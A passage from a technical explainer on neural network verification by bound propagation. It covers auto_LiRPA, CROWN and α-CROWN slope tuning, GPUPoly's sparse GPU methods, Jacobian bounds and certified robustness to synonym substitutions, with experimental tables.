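loss(θ + Δθ) ≤ loss(θ) + C whenever the length of Δθ is at most ε,

where θ stands for all the weights. Xu and colleagues trained networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons to minimise the right-hand side instead of the ordinary loss. They used only 10% or 1% of the training images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

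They then bounded how much the loss could rise if each layer's weights changed by up to 1% of their overall size. For networks trained on 10% of the data in a single batch, the new objective reduced this bound from 4.55 to 1.83 on MNIST and from 9.60 to 1.94 on FashionMNIST. Test accuracy also tended to rise, especially with very large batches.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues note that side effects of the objective could explain the better accuracy. The numbers are also upper bounds on the rise in loss, not measurements of it. Training a network on its bounds tends to tighten them, so part of the reduction may come from tighter bounds rather than a flatter loss. Plots of the loss along two directions agreed with the bounds, but two directions are a small sample.

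The choice of mode also matters in this experiment because the networks have about 55,000 weights. Forward mode would carry about 55,000 coefficients for every neuron, while a backward pass from the loss carries only one row of coefficients. By default, the weight-perturbation script in auto_LiRPA's *Examples* uses IBP for the hidden layers and one backward pass.

### Word substitutions

A pass through the graph produces a linear function of the inputs. auto_LiRPA then finds the function's smallest or largest value over the input region using a separate class for each type of perturbation, so a researcher can add a new type of region without changing the graph algorithm. For example, if the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most ε, the largest value is the value at the centre plus ε times the Euclidean length of the coefficient row.

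Xu and colleagues used this design to study sentences in which an adversary may replace up to δ words with synonyms. The network represents each word w as a vector e(w), so the linear lower bound is a constant plus one term Wᵢe(wᵢ) for each word. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i words when the adversary has replaced j of them. The last of these words either stays or changes, which gives

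g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j) + Wᵢe(wᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min Wᵢe(w′) },

where the inner minimum runs over the synonyms w′ of word i. The starting value g(0, 0) is the constant. The final bound is the smallest g(n, j) for a sentence of n words and any j up to δ.

This method, called dynamic programming, fills in a table instead of checking every sentence. For 32 words and six replacements, the table has about 200 entries. If every word had eight synonyms, there would be more than 230 billion sentences with exactly six replacements.

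IBP can't use the limit on replacements in these models. It turns each word into its own set of intervals at the start, so its bounds must cover the case where all the words change at once. With linear bounds, the library applies the limit at the end, after computing how much each word can affect the output.

The results depended heavily on the architecture. Xu and colleagues used standard training for two classifiers that judge whether short texts are positive or negative. The Transformer classified 82.0% of the test texts correctly. Using forward mode for the hidden layers and a final backward pass, the library proved that 65.0% remained correct under any single replacement and 38.7% under any six. Forward mode alone proved this for 60.6% and 35.0%, and IBP for 0.6%.

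The other classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates. It classified 84.9% of cases correctly, but the linear bounds could not prove any of them robust, even to one replacement. The library could compute bounds for the LSTM without new code, but those bounds were useless until the network had gone through certified training.

Even the Transformer result comes from an easy case. The network had only one layer, and Xu and colleagues simplified verification by removing the variance terms from its layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

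### Bounds on Jacobians

A network's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Bounding it over a region gives an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computes this limit by extending the computational graph.

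The chain rule gives the Jacobian one layer at a time:

Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁DᵢWᵢ.

Wᵢ is a weight matrix, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that layer's ReLU derivatives, which are 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. These derivatives depend on the ReLU inputs, which are already nodes in the original graph. Shi and colleagues therefore attach a second graph that calculates the Jacobian and its size, then run bound propagation on the combined graph.

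The extension did need some new mathematics. The derivative D of an unstable neuron can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it multiplies an entry J of the Jacobian that also varies. Whatever the value of D,

min(J, 0) ≤ J·D ≤ max(J, 0).

The right-hand side is ReLU(J) and the left-hand side is −ReLU(−J), so the upper line for an ordinary ReLU gives both bounds. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the bounds are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are 1.5 apart. The earlier method RecurJac used the constants −1.5 and 1.5, which are 3 apart. Shi and colleagues prove that no linear bounds on this product are tighter than the ReLU-based ones.

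Experiments by Shi and colleagues help separate the effect of software from that of theory. RecurJac's own code didn't support convolutional networks and couldn't handle the larger ones even after they were converted to fully connected form. When Shi and colleagues put RecurJac's looser bounds into their graph-based implementation, the method ran on these networks. The table gives averages over 100 test images, and lower limits are better.

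| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac's bounds, new software | New bounds, new software | Time with new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

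The new software made the old method usable on these networks, and the new mathematics then reduced the limits by a factor of 4 to 28. The better bounds would have been of little use for these networks without software that could process convolutions.

On a very small network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, where an exact solver could finish, the true constant was 12.13 and the new limit was 12.28. Nobody knows how close the limits are to the true constants on the larger networks, but the gap is probably much wider. Shi and colleagues report that they still could not handle networks with tens of convolutional layers.

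Bounds on derivatives can also prove that an output always rises with an input. Shi and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the predicted confidence rises with weekly working hours across the full range in the dataset. They could prove the same about age for 40 of the 100. According to Ecosyste.ms, the library's developers extended Jacobian bounds to more functions in December 2025, including tanh and sigmoid, to help prove that neural controllers are stable.

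### Adding an operator

If a network contains an operation that the library doesn't support, the user can supply a rule for it. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes the procedure:

1. Define the operation as a PyTorch function, with a method that gives it a name in the ONNX graph.
2. Use that function in a PyTorch module.
3. Write a class with the bounding rules.
4. Pass a dictionary that links the operation's name to the class when wrapping the model.

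The third step involves most of the work. The class's backward function implements the rule Fᵢ. It takes the coefficient matrices for the lower and upper bounds, along with the numerical limits on the operation's inputs, and returns new matrices and constants. The forward function implements Gᵢ. The library provides an interval rule for monotonic operations, so the user need not write one for them.

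The user doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network, and the new rule works in any graph.

However, the soundness proof assumes that the individual rules are correct. If a user's linear bound crosses the function it should enclose, the graph algorithm will propagate the error and return false bounds. LeanDojo's *Verification* describes one way to reduce this risk, using IBP and CROWN passes with soundness theorems for a limited set of operations.

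### Where automatic derivation breaks

The most common obstacle is an operation that has no bounding rule. auto_LiRPA only gained tunable bounds for sine, cosine and GELU, an activation function common in Transformers, in September 2023. A new library has to build its own set of rules from scratch. LeCates and Wu report that Luna supports 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

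Users can sometimes avoid writing a rule by building the operation from simpler ones that the library supports. This can make the bounds much looser, as the example of x·x shows, because the library bounds each simpler operation separately instead of bounding the combined function directly.

Tracing requires an example input with the same shape as the real input, except for the batch size. It turns a loop over the words of a sentence into a fixed sequence of operations, with one step for each word in the example, so a sentence of another length may need a new graph or padding.

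Branches in the model's code can make the bounds invalid. If the code chooses between two calculations based on the values it receives, tracing records only the branch that the example input took. Other inputs in the region might take the other branch, and the bounds would not cover them. The user has to express such a choice with operations that stay in the graph.

The rule for bounding a product of two varying quantities is often loose. Its lower bound on xy is below the true product by (x − lx)(y − ly), where lx and ly are the lower limits of x and y. If both factors lie between −1 and 1, the error is 1 at the centre and 4 at the corner where x = y = 1. Doubling the width of both intervals quadruples the error.

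An LSTM computes such products at every gate and every step, and wide bounds on one product feed into the bounds on the next. This is probably partly why the library failed to prove anything about the ordinarily trained LSTM.

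## Using sparsity to fit the computation on a GPU

A convolutional layer that outputs 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 neurons. If a backward pass bounds this layer in terms of an earlier one of the same size, a dense coefficient matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes each, they need 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on some of NVIDIA's V100 data-centre GPUs. The matrix's memory use grows with the product of the two layers' neuron counts, as *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

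Almost all of those entries are zeros. With 3 × 3 filters, each neuron depends on a 3 × 3 window across 64 channels, or 576 of 65,536 neurons. Storing only the nonzero entries takes 151 MB, about 114 times less.

GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly from the ETH Zurich group, relies on this saving. auto_LiRPA later gained a similar one.

### How the windows grow

Sparsity saves less computation as a backward pass moves toward the input, because each neuron depends on more neurons in earlier layers. Müller and colleagues define a neuron's dependence set as the neurons in an earlier layer that can affect it. One convolution back, this set is the filter's window. Two convolutions back, it is every neuron in the windows of those neurons, and so on to the input. In a plain convolutional network, the set is always a square block that spans all channels, so a program only has to track its width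 and position.

The width starts at W = 1. Going back through a convolution with f × f filters and stride s changes it to

W′ = (W − 1)s + f.

The stride s is the number of pixels the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. The first and last neurons in a window of width W are W − 1 steps apart, or (W − 1)s pixels in the earlier layer, and the filter's width adds another f pixels. The program finds the window's position by multiplying the neuron's coordinates by the strides of all the layers in between and correcting for padding at the image's edges.

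For a chain of layers like the one above, with 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, the formula gives these figures:

| Convolutions passed | Window | Coefficients per neuron | Memory for 65,536 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 151 MB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 419 MB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 7.4 GB |
| 16 | wider than the image | 65,536 | 17.2 GB |

The windows therefore help most in shallow networks and in passes that start near the input. In a very deep network, some passes end up with almost dense matrices.

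Ending each backward pass early limits how large the windows grow. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* describes Relaxed-CROWN-v, which goes back only v layers and then substitutes linear functions of the input already computed for the layer it has reached. The windows then grow through at most v convolutions, but the program has to store those functions. For the example layer and a 3,072-value image, a dense set takes about 800 MB for each of the two bounds. The bounds can also be looser, for the same reason that forward mode is looser than backward mode.

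### Packing the windows into dense blocks

The CPU version of DeepPoly already skipped zeros by storing each non-zero coefficient with the index of its neuron. This format can handle any pattern of zeros, but a GPU works best when neighbouring threads do the same operation on neighbouring numbers in memory, and a list of indices doesn't guarantee that.

GPUPoly instead stores each neuron's window as a small dense block. All the blocks in a matrix have the same shape, so the program can calculate where each coefficient belongs without a list of indices.

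For fully connected layers, GPUPoly multiplies the coefficient matrix by the layer's weights as an ordinary dense product. For a convolution it does the following for each row of the coefficient matrix:

1. Take a position in the row's current window, which holds one coefficient for each channel.
2. For each position in the filter, multiply these coefficients by the filter's weights there. This gives one number for each channel of the earlier layer.
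3. Add the results to the matching position in the new, larger window.
4. Repeat for every position in the current window.

The filter windows of neighbouring positions overlap, so GPUPoly sums the results that fall in the same place. This operation is a transposed convolution, which deep learning frameworks also use to backpropagate gradients through a convolutional layer. GPUPoly runs a separate one for every neuron it has to bound. It can process the rows and the channels of the earlier layer in parallel, which in the example gives about four million independent tasks.

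The packed form saves even more arithmetic than memory. A dense product for the example layers takes 65,536³ multiplications, or about 281 trillion. In packed form, going from the 3 × 3 window to the 5 × 5 window takes 9 × 9 × 64 × 64 multiplications per neuron, or about 22 billion in total, which is 13,000 times fewer.

Storing repeated coefficients only once could save more memory, but only until the next ReLU layer. A convolution uses the same filter everywhere, so after one step the 151 MB of coefficients contain only 36,864 different weights, repeated at each of the 1,024 positions. At the ReLU layer, each unstable neuron has its own l and u, and so its own slope, which means every position needs its own coefficients from then on.

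GPUPoly stores each coefficient as a rounding-safe interval, as ERAN's CPU analysers do. This doubles the memory the coefficients take up and makes standard matrix libraries unsuitable for multiplying them, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own multiplication routine in CUDA.

### Residual blocks

In a residual block, two branches leave the same layer and then merge. A neuron at the merge point depends on neurons in both branches, and a single window can't represent these dependencies. GPUPoly carries a separate coefficient matrix back through each branch and, like auto_LiRPA, adds the two matrices at the layer where the branches began.

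The windows from the two branches may differ in size. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution in one branch produces a window three neurons wide, while a 1 × 1 convolution in the other produces a single position. The program has to align that position with the centre of the larger window before it adds the coefficients.

### Skipping stable neurons

The other main way GPUPoly reduces computation is by leaving out rows. The intermediate bounds on a ReLU's input are used only to choose the lines around that ReLU. If quick interval bounds already put the input between 1 and 9, the ReLU passes it through unchanged, and a backward pass that narrowed the range to between 3 and 5 would lead to the same lines. GPUPoly can therefore leave that input's row out of the backward pass, which Müller and colleagues call early termination.

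GPUPoly begins with an interval pass through the whole network. At each ReLU layer it then does the following:

1. Remove the rows of all neurons that the interval bounds have shown to be stable.
2. Run the backward pass on the remaining rows.
3. Store the new bounds and run the interval pass again from this layer onwards, which may show that more neurons in later layers are stable.

GPUPoly also removes rows in the middle of a pass. At each layer it reaches, it can insert that layer's numerical bounds into the current expression to get a valid bound. If this bound proves that the neuron is stable, GPUPoly removes the neuron's row instead of propagating it further back.

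When a GPU removes rows from a matrix, thousands of threads copy the remaining rows at the same time and must not write to the same place. Each thread checks one row and records a 1 if the neuron is unstable or a 0 if it is stable. The number of 1s before an unstable row is its position in the smaller matrix. If five neurons have the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the three unstable rows go to positions 0, 1 and 2. A standard parallel algorithm called a prefix sum computes all these counts together.

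The same routine lets GPUPoly handle a matrix that is too large for the GPU's memory. It copies out a chunk of rows, runs the pass on them and then takes the next chunk. The rows don't depend on one another, so working in chunks changes the running time but not the bounds.

Skipping rows would save memory even without packed windows. If only 5% of the neurons in the example layer were unstable, a dense matrix for them would take 0.86 GB instead of 17 GB. In the worst case, every neuron is unstable and the checks save nothing, but they take little computation compared with the backward passes.

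Early termination depends on the ReLU having two straight pieces. A sigmoid curves everywhere, so tighter bounds on its input always allow tighter bounding lines, and a program can't skip any sigmoid neuron without losing precision.

Later tools use the same idea. Luna runs backward passes only for neurons that are unstable under their interval bounds, and it skips a layer's pass if there are none. Stable neurons can be skipped because tighter bounds on them would have no effect for a ReLU. LeCates and Wu justify skipping them by saying that their interval bounds are already as tight as CROWN's, which is not true in general, as the range from 1 to 9 shows. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes an option that uses earlier bounds to decide which ReLU neurons are stable and recomputes bounds only for the others.

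### GPUPoly's experiments

Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks, five for MNIST and eleven for CIFAR-10. Three had ordinary training. Two had adversarial training, which uses altered images found by projected gradient descent (PGD) but no guaranteed bounds. The other eleven had certified training, seven with DiffAI and four with CROWN-IBP, the hybrid that takes intermediate bounds from IBP and runs one backward pass from the output.

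GPUPoly ran on a V100 with 16 GB of memory, in a machine with a ten-core Xeon processor. The properties covered every correctly classified image in each 10,000-image test set, or among the first 1,000 images for the residual networks.

CROWN-IBP was also the main baseline. Müller and colleagues considered it the most precise existing method that could handle their networks, because a GPU implementation of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of them. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust and the median time per image for the fully connected and convolutional networks.

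| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | CROWN-IBP proved | GPUPoly proved | CROWN-IBP time | GPUPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,010 | ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 74% | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 55% | 91% | 0.22 ms | 0.54 ms |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 90% | 0.30 ms | 266 ms |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | 176,000 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 41% | 72% | 0.19 ms | 9.04 ms |
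| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | 176,000 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 95% | 95% | 0.19 ms | 2.92 ms |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 3,010 | ordinary | 1/500 | 0% | 81% | 0.20 ms | 8.04 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 36% | 58% | 0.32 ms | 0.73 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 36% | 61% | 0.90 ms | 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_2_255 | 230,000 | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 77% | 79% | 0.82 ms | 12.3 ms |
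| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_8_255 | 230,000 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 72% | 73% | 0.27 ms | 3.83 ms |

CROWN-IBP was faster on every network in this table, but it proved no properties on the three with ordinary training. On three of the four networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the two methods proved nearly the same number of properties, which is unsurprising because the training had tightened the bounds that CROWN-IBP computes. The exception is IBP_large_0.2, whose name suggests training with ε = 0.2. The test used a larger ε, so the training may not have covered such large changes.

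The residual networks were larger:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correct out of 1,000 | CROWN-IBP proved | GPUPoly proved | GPUPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
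| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The best-known result, in the last row, is GPUPoly's analysis of a network with 34 layers and almost a million neurons, which took a median of 34.5 ms. No earlier verifier had handled a network that large with DeepPoly's precision. But the network classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust.

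On networks with certified training, interval bounds are usually enough for most neurons, and GPUPoly finishes almost at once. When they aren't, a run can take orders of magnitude longer than the median runtime.

The two ResNet18 rows show that GPUPoly's running time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Both networks have 558,000 neurons, but GPUPoly analysed the one trained with DiffAI more than 20,000 times faster than the one trained with PGD, even though the DiffAI network was tested with a perturbation about 16 times larger. The PGD network took over six and a half minutes per image, so the 823 correctly classified images would take about 90 hours on one GPU. In a poster on the same work, Müller and colleagues describe PGD-trained networks as the exception to their speedup and report that GPUPoly takes as long on them as DeepPoly does. Early termination didn't help on these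 networks, so GPUPoly had to do essentially all the backward substitution.

The residual table leaves out the times for CROWN-IBP, which ranged from 5 to 60 seconds, because they are a poor measure of the method's speed. The public CROWN-IBP code that Müller and colleagues used didn't support residual networks, so they wrote their own version, which lacked many of the original's optimisations, such as processing images in batches. According to Ecosyste.ms, auto_LiRPA had supported ResNeXt and WideResNet, two kinds of residual network, since June 2020, so a faster baseline was probably available.

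### Comparison with DeepPoly on a CPU

A separate experiment compared GPUPoly with the parallel CPU version of DeepPoly on the first 500 test images. The CPU version ran on a faster 14-core, 2.6 GHz Xeon. The two verifiers have the same precision, so the table gives one figure for the properties proved. The last column is the ratio of the median times.

| Network | Training | Proved | CPU DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Speedup |
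|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | ordinary | 334 of 493 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 441 of 487 | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | ordinary | 428 of 495 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | ordinary | 219 of 282 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 127 of 226 | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 138 of 232 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

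The text of the GPUPoly paper gives a speedup of up to 250 times on networks with ordinary training, but the measured times in its table imply speedups of 900 to 1,900 times.

The speedup of 68,000 came partly from early termination, not just from the GPU. The CPU version ran a complete backward pass for every ReLU input, while GPUPoly skipped most of these passes on the DiffAI networks. A CPU program with early termination would also have been much faster on those networks. The speedups on networks with ordinary training are a better indication of the GPU's contribution, although GPUPoly may have skipped some rows there too.

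The experiments don't measure the effect of the packed windows on speed either. Two of the three networks with ordinary training are fully connected and have no windows to pack, yet their speedups are about as large as ConvSuper's. To separate the effects, Müller and colleagues would have needed to run GPUPoly with dense matrices or without early termination. The clearest evidence for the windows concerns memory, since GPUPoly finished on networks where the dense implementation of CROWN did not.

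### The objection to PyTorch, and patches

Müller and colleagues report that existing PyTorch implementations, including the one by Xu and colleagues, ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. They used this failure to argue against building verifiers on general deep learning frameworks, because they thought PyTorch and TensorFlow could not exploit the sparsity in DeepPoly's matrices.

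That limit is plausible for dense matrices. If two layers of such a network have 50,000 neurons each, the matrices for the lower and upper bounds together take 20 GB, more memory than the V100 had.

The objection was soon out of date. The GPUPoly paper first appeared in July 2020, and on 31 October that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, auto_LiRPA added a memory-efficient way to compute backward bounds for convolutional layers on a GPU. The library includes a script that compares this method, called "patches", with the dense form.

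A patch is the block of coefficients for one neuron's window, which is also what GPUPoly packs. A set of patches is equivalent to a convolution with a different filter at each position, instead of the same filter throughout. The library also stores a stride and a padding value, which determine where each patch sits in the earlier layer.

All the steps of a backward pass have a version for patches:

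- **Convolution.** A transposed convolution turns each patch into a larger one, and the library updates the stride and padding.
- **ReLU.** The library cuts the layer's slopes into windows that match the patches and multiplies the two entry by entry.
- **Input.** The library cuts the image into matching windows and combines each with its patch to get a numerical bound.

PyTorch already has fast GPU routines for transposed convolutions and for cutting an array into windows, so a framework can exploit this kind of sparsity. The memory problem came from how the early PyTorch implementations stored their matrices. Bounds computed in PyTorch also stay differentiable, whereas GPUPoly's hand-written CUDA code would need separate gradient code for certified training or for tuning relaxation slopes.

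GPUPoly kept some advantages, notably its protection against rounding errors. But its code suits one family of methods, and other kinds of bounds produce different patterns of zeros. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a more general format with blocks of varying sizes.

By September 2022, auto_LiRPA supported the large CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet models in that year's VNN-COMP. Patches probably helped, though other changes to the library in those two years also improved its scalability.

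### When the library uses dense matrices

Patches work only when each neuron depends on a limited window. Passes that start from a fully connected layer use dense matrices instead, because each neuron in that layer depends on the whole previous layer. These matrices are usually small. Bounding ten outputs in terms of the 65,536-neuron layer takes a 2.6 MB matrix, and bounding a hidden layer of 512 neurons takes a 134 MB one. The passes that would need the most memory start from wide convolutional layers, where patches apply.

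Patches also stop saving memory once they are larger than the image. With 64 channels, a 33 × 33 patch has 69,696 entries, while a dense row for the 32 × 32 layer has 65,536. The extra entries cover positions outside the image, so converting to a dense matrix at this point reduces memory use.

The structure of the graph can also force the library to convert patches to dense matrices. An operation that rearranges a layer's neurons can destroy the windows, and some operations have no rule for patches. When two branches meet and one carries a dense matrix, the library has to convert the other before adding them.

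Users of α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier built on auto_LiRPA, can choose the form. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to the verifier, lists "patches" as the default and warns that it may not support every architecture. The alternative, "matrix", is slower but supports more architectures. CTRAIN, a library for certified training, also defaults to patches. LeCates and Wu instead describe the default in their experiments as dense matrices with automatic switching to patches. Anyone comparing running times or memory between tools should check which form each used.

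The MATLAB interface also has settings that resemble GPUPoly's other savings. One, on by default, makes the intermediate bounds sparse. Another sets the batch size for CROWN passes, and its default of one billion is so high that the verifier normally doesn't split the work into batches.

Some programs keep the dense form for simplicity. A function in LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* builds the full matrix of a convolution, which simplifies proofs by giving the layer the same form as any other affine layer. For the example layer, this would turn 36,864 filter weights into a 17 GB matrix.

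### Where a GPU does not help

LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets, first with 40 CPU cores and then with an A100 GPU added. Both tools computed CROWN bounds with 20 rounds of slope tuning and a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

The GPU mattered most for the CIFAR-100 networks, which have between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights. On CPUs, auto_LiRPA finished 100 of the 200 problems and timed out on every problem with the larger network. With the GPU, it finished all 200, in 25 seconds on average. Luna finished 170 on CPUs and all 200 with the GPU.

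Both tools were slower with the GPU on small networks. For the ACAS Xu networks, the average time rose from 6.2 to 13.1 seconds with auto_LiRPA and from 1.4 to 3.9 seconds with Luna. auto_LiRPA was slower with the GPU on nine of the 11 sets. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different servers. The likely cause of the slowdown is the time needed to start the GPU software and move data to the GPU. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, and its coefficient matrices are far too small to use a GPU's full capacity.

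## Tightening bounds by gradient descent

CROWN and DeepPoly set each relaxation slope to 0 or 1, one neuron at a time, without accounting for that neuron's effect on the output. α-CROWN instead tunes the slopes together by gradient descent to improve the final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Fast and Complete* (2020) and computed the gradients with auto_LiRPA, a library that several of them had built. The public version of auto_LiRPA gained α-CROWN in July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms.

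### The tuning loop

A backward bound pass consists of matrix products, multiplications by slopes, and a sum of absolute values at the input, all of which PyTorch can differentiate. It can also differentiate the choice between upper and lower lines, because the program splits the coefficient matrix into positive and negative parts and multiplies each by its own slopes. The derivative jumps where a coefficient changes sign, but PyTorch has a fixed convention for the value there.

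The numerical bound is therefore a function of the slopes with a computable gradient. To raise a lower bound, the program does the following:

1. Run the bound pass with the current slopes.
2. Differentiate the resulting bound with respect to each slope.
3. Move each slope a step in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Set any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the bound proves the property.

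If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound, the loop looks for

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

*Fast and Complete* prints the outer maximum as a minimum, which is a slip. LeCates and Wu give the correct form.

The line αy lies below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1, so the bound is sound in every round. The program can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far. A bad step size or a bug in the gradient code can make the bound looser but not unsound, as long as the slopes stay between 0 and 1.

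The code that tunes the slopes therefore doesn't have to be trusted. TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration* describes a design based on this, in which a separate optimiser tunes the slopes and the proof assistant Lean stores them for checking a certificate.

### The two-input example again

In the earlier network, z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Using the lower lines with slopes α1 and α2 gives

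z ≥ (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is −(α1 + α2) − |α1 − α2|, which equals −2·max(α1, α2).

With both slopes at 1, the bound is −2. PyTorch takes the derivative of an absolute value at zero to be 0, so the derivative with respect to each slope is −1. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves both slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound to −1. The second step moves them to 0 and raises the bound to 0, the true minimum.

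With starting slopes of 1 and 0.5, the linear bound is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is lowest at x1 = x2 = −1. At that point, the inputs to the first and second ReLUs are −2 and 0, and these are the derivatives of the bound with respect to the two slopes. Reducing the first slope therefore raises the bound at that point, while changing the second has no effect there.

The first step therefore changes only α1, from 1 to 0. The worst input is now x1 = −1, x2 = 1, where the second ReLU receives −2, so the next step changes α2 from 0.5 to −0.5. A line with that slope would equal 1 at y = −2, where the ReLU is 0, so it would no longer be a lower bound. Clamping sets α2 to 0 and makes the line valid again.

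### Why intermediate slopes help

DeepPoly's tie rule would have chosen slopes of 0 in that example without any tuning. In other cases, neither 0 nor 1 is good. Let h = x1 + x2 and

o = ReLU(h) − ½h.

This equals ½|h|, so its minimum is 0. The lower line gives o ≥ (α − ½)h, and the right side can fall to −2|α − ½|. Slopes of α = 0 and α = 1 both give a lower bound of −1, while α = ½ gives the exact minimum of 0.

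The line ½h is the average of the two lower lines, 0 and h. Tuning searches for the best mixture of the two and avoids the splitting that keeping both lines would cause.

A linear program can keep both lower lines and the upper line for every unstable neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy way to solve this linear program. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program. Gradient steps may not find those slopes, because the problem can have several local optima.

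### Tuning the intermediate bounds

α-CROWN can nevertheless beat the linear program, because it can also improve the intermediate bounds. Suppose that a later ReLU receives z − 1. The upper bound on z is 3, so this input is at most 2. With slopes of 1, its lower limit is −3, and the upper line has height 1.2 at zero. With slopes of 0, its lower limit is −1, and the height falls to 0.67. Tuning the slopes in the first layer has tightened the line in the second.

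The slope u/(u − l) of an upper line is a function of earlier slopes, and software can differentiate through this chain. A linear program has to treat l and u as fixed numbers, because making them variables would introduce products and quotients of variables.

Xu and colleagues plotted one such case over 200 rounds. The CROWN bound started well below the linear program's bound but soon rose above it. A new linear program built from the tuned intermediate bounds gave a slightly tighter bound than both. They report that tuning on a GPU can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

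### What tuning gains and costs

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with zero rounds of tuning, and says that T rounds take T full backward passes. Computing the gradients takes additional time and memory. PyTorch has to keep the coefficient matrices until the round ends because the derivative with respect to a slope depends on the coefficient that the slope multiplied.

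In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) measured the gain and the computation required on two MNIST networks from ERAN's collection, each with six layers of 500 neurons. They used 100 images, ε = 8/255, four CPU cores, and 20 rounds each for the lower and upper bounds.

| Activation | Proved before tuning | Proved after tuning | Total time before | Total time after |
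|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 16.3 s | 3,185 s |
| tanh | 10 | 20 | 18.5 s | 3,579 s |

Tuning doubled the number of proofs for the tanh network, but both runs took more than 190 times as long with tuning. Each of the 40 rounds took, on average, about five times as long as the whole analysis without tuning.

Tuning the slopes takes extra computation but can save time overall when a verifier would otherwise have to split the problem many times. Xu and colleagues ran branch and bound on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLU neurons, using 100 rounds of tuning for the original problem and 10 for each later batch of subproblems. On the easiest group of properties, verification took an average of 587 seconds with untuned slopes and 12 seconds with tuned ones.

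Certified training computes new bounds at every step, which makes the extra rounds of gradient descent less practical. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses plain CROWN during training for this reason.

### Choices the algorithm leaves open

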